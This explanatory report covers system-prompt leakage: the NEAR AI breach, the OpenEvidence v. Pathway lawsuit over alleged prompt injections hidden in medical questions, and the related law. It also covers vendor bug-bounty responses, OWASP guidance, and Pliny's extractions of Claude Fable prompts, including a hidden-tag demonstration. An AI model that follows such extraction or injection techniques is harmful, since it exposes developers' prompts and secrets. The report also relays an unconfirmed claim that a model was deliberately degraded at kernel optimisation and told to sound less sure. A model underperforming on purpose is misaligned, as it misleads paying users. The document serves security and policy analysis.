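NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode. The intruder also obtained the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. An agent's settings often include its instructions, so this may have exposed some system prompts.

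### Reducing the exposure

Developers can reduce the risk by sending requests directly to the company that runs the model. Dragos considers this the smallest exposure short of running a model oneself. Developers who stay with OpenRouter can restrict their requests to Zero Data Retention endpoints and exclude providers that may store data. OpenRouter allows such providers by default, and turning off training on one's data doesn't exclude them.

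Dragos also recommends that developers plant bait credentials in what they send and treat any use of them as an incident. If the bait were in a public chatbot's system prompt, its use would not show that the host had leaked it, because a user could have extracted it by asking the chatbot for its instructions. To test the host, the developer would have to put the bait in requests that no outside user can reach and use a different credential for each provider.

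## OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical: a lawsuit over an extracted system prompt

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, an American company with a chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts over an alleged attempt to take the chatbot's system prompt. Nobody has shown that Pathway obtained the prompt, and the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the prompt was a trade secret. But the companies' filings set out most of the legal arguments that the owner of a stolen prompt could use in the United States, and the main replies.

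### What OpenEvidence alleged

OpenEvidence's chatbot answers clinical questions using recent medical research. Members of the public could ask it two questions a week. Healthcare professionals had unlimited use of a more powerful version, but they had to register with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier of a medical professional in Florida. It alleges that he sent the chatbot dozens of prompt injections that November, some of which hid a request for the system prompt inside a medical question. On December 19, OpenEvidence sent a letter demanding that Pathway stop, and it alleges that Pathway tried to use the platform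 again afterwards.

OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt and used it to improve its own product. Lawyers use this phrase for allegations their client believes but can't yet prove.

OpenEvidence sued for theft of trade secrets, computer misuse, breach of contract, circumvention of copyright protection, and unfair competition under Massachusetts law. Among other things, it asked the court to order the destruction of any Pathway product derived from OpenEvidence's secrets.

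### Pathway's reply

In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the alleged attack as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. OpenEvidence left those answers out of its complaint.

Pathway said that Mullie had no NPI because he was a Canadian doctor, and that he had registered under his own name and email address. It also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead, who wasn't a doctor, of posing as one to try Pathway's product. Pathway said it had offered its product since October 2021, a month before OpenEvidence was founded.

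### How the dispute ended

Doximity, which runs a professional network for American doctors, then bought Pathway for $63 million, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Doximity Acquires Pathway, a Leader in AI Clinical Reference*. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar allegations. In October 2025, before the court had ruled on Pathway's motion, OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit and said it would pursue those allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)).

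OpenEvidence added Pathway to the Doximity suit six days later. A Doximity quarterly report (2026) lists the claims in the amended complaint as computer misuse, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). The list includes neither trade secrets nor circumvention.

On January 22, 2026, the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let OpenEvidence's other three claims continue. In ruling on whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support the claim, so the order doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. It also doesn't show that asking a chatbot for its prompt is illegal, since the allegations included posing as doctors to gain access.

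The case paused for mediation in June, and the companies had settled by October 20, according to *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026). OpenEvidence had settled its third suit, against Veracity Health, the previous autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

### Can a prompt be a trade secret if the chatbot will recite it?

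OpenEvidence sued under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Act requires a trade secret to be valuable because it isn't generally known and others can't readily work it out by proper means, and it requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win, the owner must also show misappropriation, for example that a rival acquired the secret through misrepresentation.

OpenEvidence said that only the few employees who worked on the prompt could see it and that all staff signed confidentiality agreements. It also said that its terms of use prohibited prompt injection and that it had trained its model to resist such attacks. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, predicts that courts applying Massachusetts law will keep looking for contractual and technical limits like these. But it notes that OpenEvidence couldn't lock its prompt away as a manufacturer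 might a blueprint, because the chatbot needs the prompt to answer every question.

Chambers compares the prompt with the source code of ordinary software. A company can sell a program and keep its source code secret, because customers get a compiled version that is hard to turn back into source code. But if a chatbot reveals its prompt to anyone who asks, a rival can argue that the prompt is readily ascertainable and so isn't a trade secret.

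Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, so one successful attack shouldn't be enough to end protection, though a court would probably care how difficult the attack was. Direct requests worked on 95% of the custom GPTs that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024. A builder who had done nothing to stop such requests would have a weak case, and a developer who filtered the chatbot's answers and tested it against known attacks would have a much better one. A defensive instruction shows that the developer wanted secrecy, but a defendant could now cite plenty of published evidence that such instructions often fail.

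OpenEvidence also had a problem if its defences had worked, because Pathway would then have acquired nothing. Pathway argued that the act doesn't cover failed attempts. This is a strong reply to a claim for damages, but the act also allows injunctions against threatened misappropriation, which may be why OpenEvidence repeatedly described the theft as "actual or threatened".

Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence never identified its secret. OpenEvidence called the prompt a "brain" and a "crown jewel" but didn't show it to the court, even in a confidential filing. An owner has to explain which parts of a prompt go beyond common practice. An instruction to answer accurately and cite recent studies would hardly qualify, and Pathway pointed out that some AI companies publish their system prompts.

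Proving that a rival used the prompt could be even harder. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises this difficulty in discussing xAI's suit against OpenAI over source code and other secrets. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI hadn't adequately alleged misappropriation, so the court never reached the question of use. A rival's prompt is normally hidden too, and two medical chatbots might give similar answers because they use similar models and studies. A watermark in the prompt could provide some evidence, but only if it survived rewriting.

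### Is a question to a chatbot unauthorised access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for an improper purpose.

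Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's chatbot was a public website, because anyone could ask it a question without logging in. It cited *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a federal appeals court found that the act probably doesn't apply to information on websites open to everyone. But OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had used someone else's number to get into the full version, which was only for registered professionals. If so, his access could have been unauthorised regardless of what he typed.

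Without the false identity, the claim would be much weaker. A public chatbot is open to messages from strangers, and the system prompt isn't in a separate password-protected area. A developer might argue that the model's training to refuse certain requests is also a kind of barrier, but it is far from clear that a court would agree.

Pathway cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) for the rule that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the act. But in the same decision, the court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. This helps OpenEvidence, which alleged that Pathway came back after its December letter, although the decision isn't binding in Massachusetts.

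A company that sues under the act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over that investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway replied that only technical harm counts, such as damaged data or interrupted service. But the act's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence, so OpenEvidence had a reasonable argument.

### Does a prompt injection break a digital lock?

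The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a film. OpenEvidence argued that its registration checks and the defences built into its platform were such controls.

Pathway relied partly on a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office, which considered whether researchers needed an exemption to test AI models. The Office found that this part of the act didn't prevent them from using adversarial prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Pathway took this to mean that such prompts aren't circumvention, because technically they are no different from ordinary ones. The Office was considering research, but the technical point also applies to a competitor's attempt to copy a prompt. A court could still disagree with the Office, but OpenEvidence later left out this claim, so the judge in the Doximity case didn't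 have to consider it.

### Do terms of use bind the person asking?

To prove breach of contract, an owner has to show that the user agreed to the terms, broke them and caused harm. OpenEvidence's terms said that anyone who used the service accepted them, and they prohibited impersonation and attempts to get around protective technology.

American courts often refuse to enforce terms that a website merely posts, because a visitor may never have seen them. They are more willing to enforce terms that a user has to click to accept. Pathway emphasised that OpenEvidence never asked unregistered visitors to agree to its terms. That is a good defence for someone who never registered, but Mullie had, so much would depend on what the registration page showed him.

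Harm is harder to prove if the chatbot revealed nothing. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who finds a leaked prompt in a public collection hasn't promised the developer anything. But contract is probably the legal protection that developers can improve most easily, because they can explicitly ban prompt extraction and make every user accept the ban before sending a first message.

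### Copyright protects the words but not the method

OpenEvidence didn't sue Pathway for copying the text of its prompt, so the case didn't test whether ordinary copyright protects prompts. Copyright protects original expression by a human author. A long system prompt with its own explanations and examples could well qualify. A short list of common image modifiers probably has too little original expression, and a prompt written entirely by a chatbot has no human author.

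Copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods, so it wouldn't stop someone from writing a prompt that does the same thing in different words. A rival who reworded the maths tutor's instructions would have taken only a teaching method, which anyone may use.

The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI and copyright is mainly relevant to a prompt's output. It concluded that, with current technology, writing prompts doesn't by itself give a person enough control over the output to be its author. So if a seller's sample picture came straight from a prompt, the seller probably has no copyright in it to enforce against a thief who makes similar pictures.

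### Inferring a marketplace prompt from its sample

A thief who infers a PromptBase template from its sample, as PRSA does, would have a good defence to most of these claims. The seller has published the sample, and the thief can test guesses on a model they are allowed to use. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also explicitly excludes reverse engineering from the improper means of acquiring a secret.

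OpenEvidence accepted that AI companies may test a competitor's chatbot by studying its normal outputs, and compared this to a soft-drink maker buying a rival's drink and tasting it. It compared prompt injection to sneaking into the rival's premises to get the recipe. Inferring a template from a published sample is much closer to tasting the drink, so even OpenEvidence's argument leaves room for this kind of theft.

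A marketplace prompt is also a doubtful trade secret because anyone can buy it for about four dollars. If every buyer has to keep it confidential, the seller could argue that it is still secret, but that argument becomes less plausible as sales increase.

The marketplace's terms are a bigger obstacle for the thief. PromptBase prohibits prompt theft, according to Zhao and colleagues, but someone who only looked at a public listing may never have agreed to the site's terms. If the thief did agree, the contract may be with PromptBase and not the seller. PromptBase could still remove a copy from its site without going to court. The seller has a stronger case against a buyer who resells the original text, because that buyer copied the wording rather than reverse engineering it.

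### Extracting a hidden system prompt

Someone who extracts a hidden system prompt takes a greater legal risk. The developer never offered the text for sale, and lying about one's identity to get it could count as improper means. If the attacker then runs a rival chatbot on the exact text, the developer may also have a copyright claim.

The developer needs evidence, though. OpenEvidence ran its own service, so it could search its records and find messages from an account in Mullie's name. The builder of a custom GPT has no such records and might learn of a theft only when a copy appears. The builder also depends on OpenAI for the chatbot's access controls and for the terms that users accept, which makes it harder to sue a user for breach of contract.

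An attacker could also infer a hidden prompt by asking the chatbot ordinary questions. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* warns that such reverse engineering is becoming more realistic as models get better at sustained reasoning. Trade-secret law may well allow this if the attacker is permitted to use the service, but a developer could prohibit it by contract. If the attacker registered with someone else's credentials, the developer could still sue over the access, even if the attacker asked only medical questions.

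## Bug reports and published prompts: what vendors disclose

OpenEvidence called its system prompt a crown jewel, while Anthropic publishes part of its own online. Companies also disagree about whether a leaked prompt is a security flaw, which affects how they respond to researchers who report leaks.

### Reporting an attack that has no patch

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the company privately, give it time to release a fix, and then publish, a practice known as responsible disclosure. Yang and colleagues followed this practice for PRSA. They told PromptBase, OpenAI, the vendor OpenGPT, and the developers of every prompt and application they had tested.

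However, they had no tested fix, so they advised taking high-risk prompts off sale for a time. This is expensive for sellers, because a prompt earns nothing while it is unlisted but may still sell after a thief has copied it. Temporary removal also makes sense only if a defence is on the way.

Yang and colleagues reworded or altered every commercial prompt shown in their paper and got the developers' permission to include it. They released their source code and data, except for material that raised ethical concerns. Deng and colleagues were more cautious with PromptThief and withdrew their attack code from public view. Open code lets other researchers check the results and test defences, but it can also help thieves for years if there is no patch.

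According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, the 2026 survey of 1,200 applications, all six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports of leaks. The results omit the platforms' names, which protects the platforms but prevents a developer choosing between them from seeing which one leaks least.

### Is a leaked prompt a bug?

Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers some credit under their bug bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four companies (OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent) recognised the risk but did not formally rate it.

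The paper illustrates the vendors' thinking with a quotation from OpenAI's public policy, which excludes "model safety issues" from its bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The quoted passage is about model safety in general, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a report about a particular prompt. But the reasoning applies to most prompt leaks, because blocking one request for the prompt leaves many others that might work.

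The map key in the travel planner's prompt was one developer's mistake, and the developer fixed it by cancelling the key. A bounty scheme could reasonably pay for leaks like that one and treat cases where a model repeats ordinary instructions as known behaviour.

A single rating for all leaks hides this difference. In the survey, at least 85% of the leaking applications exposed only their task instructions. A security rating of "medium" seems too high for most of these, and too low for the few other applications that exposed working credentials. A developer whose prompt contains no secrets may still lose business to a copy, but a copied prompt doesn't endanger the systems and users that bug bounties mainly exist to protect.

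### OWASP's advice: assume that users can read the prompt

The most widely cited guidance comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks in software. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the seventh entry on its 2025 list for applications built on language models, says that a system prompt is not a secret and that developers shouldn't use it as a security control. In OWASP's view, the real flaw is entrusting the prompt with things like passwords or decisions about who may see what.

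OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who reads the prompt could get around the limit. The danger comes from relying on the model to enforce the limit, because a cleverly worded message might then bypass it even if the sender has never seen the prompt. If the bank's payment system rejects transfers over the limit, knowing the figure doesn't help an attacker.

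OWASP therefore recommends keeping keys, database names and lists of user permissions in systems that the model can't read. Ordinary code should check permissions, since it applies the same rule every time and leaves an auditable record. A separate program should also inspect the model's answers. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises using several agents, each with the least access it needs. For the insurance agent described earlier, the server would check that a claim belongs to the customer before returning it, so no wording of the request could retrieve a stranger's claim.

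OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3. The entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and has dropped to eighth place, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It covers everything the application gives the model without showing the user, including tool definitions and retrieved documents. Researchers have extracted the same kinds of content from agents.

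The new edition treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and rates its severity anywhere from informational to critical. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary by the training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker who obtains only an agent's tool definitions. The attacker has no password, but knows which tools to target and what values they accept. SecureFlag advises developers to give the model only the tools each task requires and to keep hints about permissions out of the tool descriptions.

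The drop from seventh to eighth is weak evidence of how common leaks are. Three-quarters of the ranking comes from a vote by practitioners. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. A leaked prompt may never enter these databases if the vendor doesn't consider it a vulnerability, so the incident data probably undercounts leaks.

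Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". This is security advice, and a developer can follow it by keeping passwords out of a prompt while still trying to stop competitors from reading the prompt, which may have commercial value. A defendant in a case like OpenEvidence's might still cite the advice as evidence that the industry doesn't expect prompts to stay secret.

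### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for claude.ai and its mobile apps, along with earlier versions. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's developer documentation also includes guidance to help customers reduce leaks of their own prompts, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026).

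Willison keeps a public record of every change to the published prompts. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, he found a long new section of instructions not to reproduce song lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence.

The comparison also turned up rules that Anthropic had removed. In the Fable 5 prompt, published in English on its page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told the model never to ask people to keep talking to it and never to thank them merely for reaching out. Willison's automated summary lists these rules among those missing from the Fable 5.1 prompt. The removal is relevant to anyone worried about people becoming dependent on chatbots, and they could find out about it because both versions were public. It doesn't show that Claude now behaves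 differently, though, since Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model or moved the rules elsewhere.

Some rules seem to be kept outside the published prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation. But when Willison asked about the tool, Claude described detailed rules for using it, such as trying to redirect the conversation several times and then giving a clear warning. Claude said the rules came from one of several separate blocks of instructions that the application adds for features such as memory and web search. Claude could have made this up, but the rules were more detailed than the ones Anthropic had removed, so Willison is probably right that important parts of the prompt are unpublished.

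Anthropic describes the text on its page as the core system prompt. It doesn't claim that the text is the whole prompt, although a reader could easily assume it is.

### Fable 5.2: 31,881 characters or 953,659?

A much bigger gap appeared in November 2026. A little over two hours after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, a well-known extractor who uses the name Pliny posted what was supposedly its full system prompt. The file has 953,659 characters, while the version Anthropic published the same day has 31,881, or about 3.3% as many. These figures come from a Chinese news site, in 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), which also gives a breakdown:

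| Text | Characters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published prompt | 31,881 |
| Extracted rules on behaviour, memory and safety | about 196,000 |
| Extracted definitions of 128 tools | about 330,000 |
| Extracted text of 44 skills | about 428,000 |

Tools and skills account for about 82% of the difference in length between the extracted text and Anthropic's published prompt. The definition of one tool, for building small web applications, is 37,794 characters, longer than the entire published prompt. One skill covers phoning a restaurant to book a table, and another covers filing an expense claim. Leaving these out is easier to defend than leaving out rules about how Claude treats people. But even without them, the extracted text is six times as long as the published prompt.

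How much of the file is genuine is unconfirmed. 凤凰网 reports no response from Anthropic, and it isn't clear which product the text came from. The article says Pliny broke into Claude Code, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an Anthropic employee who says the Fable 5 models work better with shorter prompts. The cut may not have included tools and skills, but restaurant bookings and expense claims would also be odd in a coding agent. If the file came from Claude Code or Cowork, comparing its length with that of the claude.ai prompt is misleading, because Anthropic has never published the prompts for those products.

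The model may not receive the whole file at once. At roughly four characters per token, the file would be about 240,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the million that Fable 5.2 can process. Much of the file may be skills that Claude opens only when a task requires them, rather than a prompt that precedes every message.

Anyone with the right product could easily test some details. For example, according to the article, Claude can't delete files on a user's computer by default, and if the user doesn't approve a deletion, it moves the files to a folder named "_to_delete". Seeing this behavior would support that passage, but there are thousands of lines to check.

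*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares extracted prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The extracted Fable 5 passage on bullet points matches the one Anthropic published word for word. So the extracted prompts contain real instructions, but the match can't confirm the unpublished parts, because a published passage is the easiest part for anyone to get right.

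Press reports can also make a leak seem more revealing than it is. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) covers Pliny's extraction of the Fable 5.1 prompt, which ran to about 275,000 characters, compared with 27,000 in the published version. The first "secret" it describes is a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog and other known characters. Anthropic had published that ban itself, with Sonic as an example, and Willison quoted it on September 2, the day the article appeared.

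### Grok's prompts and the public collections

xAI began publishing its prompts after a public failure. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and put Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users had seen the strange replies but had no way to look up the instruction that caused them.

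Publishing a prompt gives users this kind of check only if the vendor uses that prompt. Extraction can help test this. JustAsk extracted a prompt from Grok that closely matched the published one, which suggests xAI was publishing roughly what it used.

Outsiders have built collections of prompts from companies that publish less. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, one of the largest, system_prompts_leaks, has over 55,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Pliny runs another, and OWASP links to several collections in its 2025 entry on prompt leakage.

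People use these collections for research and to learn how large companies write prompts. Breunig uses them to study product decisions. For example, the Fable 5 prompt allowed unrequested bullet points only where they were essential for clarity, while the Fable 5.1 prompt allows them where they help. He argues that such changes show how developers keep adjusting prompts to suit a new model's quirks and the product's design.

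Collections also include GPT Store prompts from individual builders. A large company can respond to exposure by changing its product or going to court, but someone who built a custom GPT in their spare time may not know their prompt has been collected.

### The case for keeping prompts secret

One argument for keeping prompts secret is that they cost money to develop, and a competitor who obtains the text gets the results of that work for free. If the 44 extracted skills are genuine, for example, someone had to work out how long Claude should wait on hold with a restaurant before giving up.

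This argument is weaker for a company whose prompts appear online within hours of each release. Anthropic would lose little more by publishing its prompts, because competitors can already read extracted copies, although an official version would be more reliable. A competitor would also need a model that could follow such detailed instructions equally well. The argument is very strong for someone selling prompts on PromptBase, because the text is all they have to sell.

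Another argument is that some rules work better when people don't know exactly what they are. Anthropic makes this point in its published prompt, which tells Claude to state the principle behind a child-safety refusal but not the details that triggered it, because explaining the boundary teaches people how to rephrase the request. The same prompt names six warnings that Anthropic may insert into a conversation, such as "cyber_warning", but doesn't give their text.

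The usual reply is that a rule in the model's context isn't well hidden, so determined abusers will find it. OWASP points out that they could also work out many rules by trial and error. Secrecy may still stop casual abusers, who won't search GitHub or send dozens of test messages. But if a detection method depends on secrecy, it belongs in a separate classifier that checks messages without passing its criteria to the chatbot, so an attacker can't make the chatbot repeat them.

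Tool definitions raise a similar problem because they give an attacker specific targets, as the BrowserUse test showed. But the prompts of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are already public, so those agents have to rely on permissions and other controls for security. An agent that would become unsafe if people knew the names of its tools needs better controls, whether or not its developer publishes the names. Until it has those controls, keeping the definitions private is a sensible precaution.

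### The case for publishing them

The main argument for publishing system prompts is accountability. A system prompt can affect the answers millions of people get about politics, health or the company itself, and a user who sees only the answers can't tell which ones reflect an instruction.

The Fable 5.2 file contains a possible example. According to 凤凰网, line 119 shows that Anthropic deliberately trained the model to be worse at optimising accelerator kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. The prompt also reportedly tells Claude to be less confident about such work and to check outside documentation. 凤凰网 infers that Anthropic wants to stop others from using Claude to speed up the training of their own AI. Both the passage and the motive are unconfirmed. If the passage is real, customers who pay for this kind of programming have good reason to want to know about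 the change, and they learned of it from an extractor.

A published prompt doesn't fully explain a model's behaviour, because training also shapes that behaviour and the published text may omit the most important part. Anthropic currently publishes one layer of the prompt and omits others, including rules that directly affect users. For example, under the rules in the extracted file, Claude reportedly may not store salaries or medical diagnoses in its long-term memory, or use phrases like "according to my memory", which might make users feel watched. Users would learn more from the rules on memory and privacy than from the definitions of 128 tools, and publishing those rules would probably help competitors less.

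A developer who knows that the prompt will be public also won't rely on its secrecy to protect an API key or a home address. 凤凰网 describes a demonstration of how weak such secrets can be. About an hour after posting the Fable 5.2 file, Pliny put "I like turtles" inside a hidden tag that the website attaches to each message. Claude replied twice that the message was blank. When Pliny asked it to guess his favourite animal, it answered "turtle".

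But a developer can get the same security benefit without publishing the prompt, by writing it as though users will read it, as OWASP recommends. Many developers would still prefer that copying take some effort, and the risk of a leak doesn't oblige them to give the prompt away. Accountability is therefore a better argument for publication than security, since nobody can hold a company to instructions they can't see.

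### Why a large lab and a small seller may differ

Accountability matters most for companies like Anthropic and xAI. Their prompts affect a huge number of people who never chose them, and the companies can publish the rules without giving up their main product, the model. Secrecy also protects these companies less than it protects most developers, because skilled people try to extract their prompts as soon as a new model appears.

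A seller on PromptBase is in nearly the opposite position. A template for radio advertisements affects few people besides its buyers, who can read all of it once they have paid. Publishing it would destroy its value without making anyone more accountable, so the seller and the marketplace both have good reason to keep the text private until someone buys it.

Developers of hosted applications fall between the two. OpenEvidence's chatbot answers doctors' clinical questions, so doctors and patients have an interest in some of its instructions, such as how to choose between conflicting studies or whether to favour any company's products. OpenEvidence could publish those rules and keep the rest of the prompt private. A competitor would learn something from them, but probably much less than from the full prompt.
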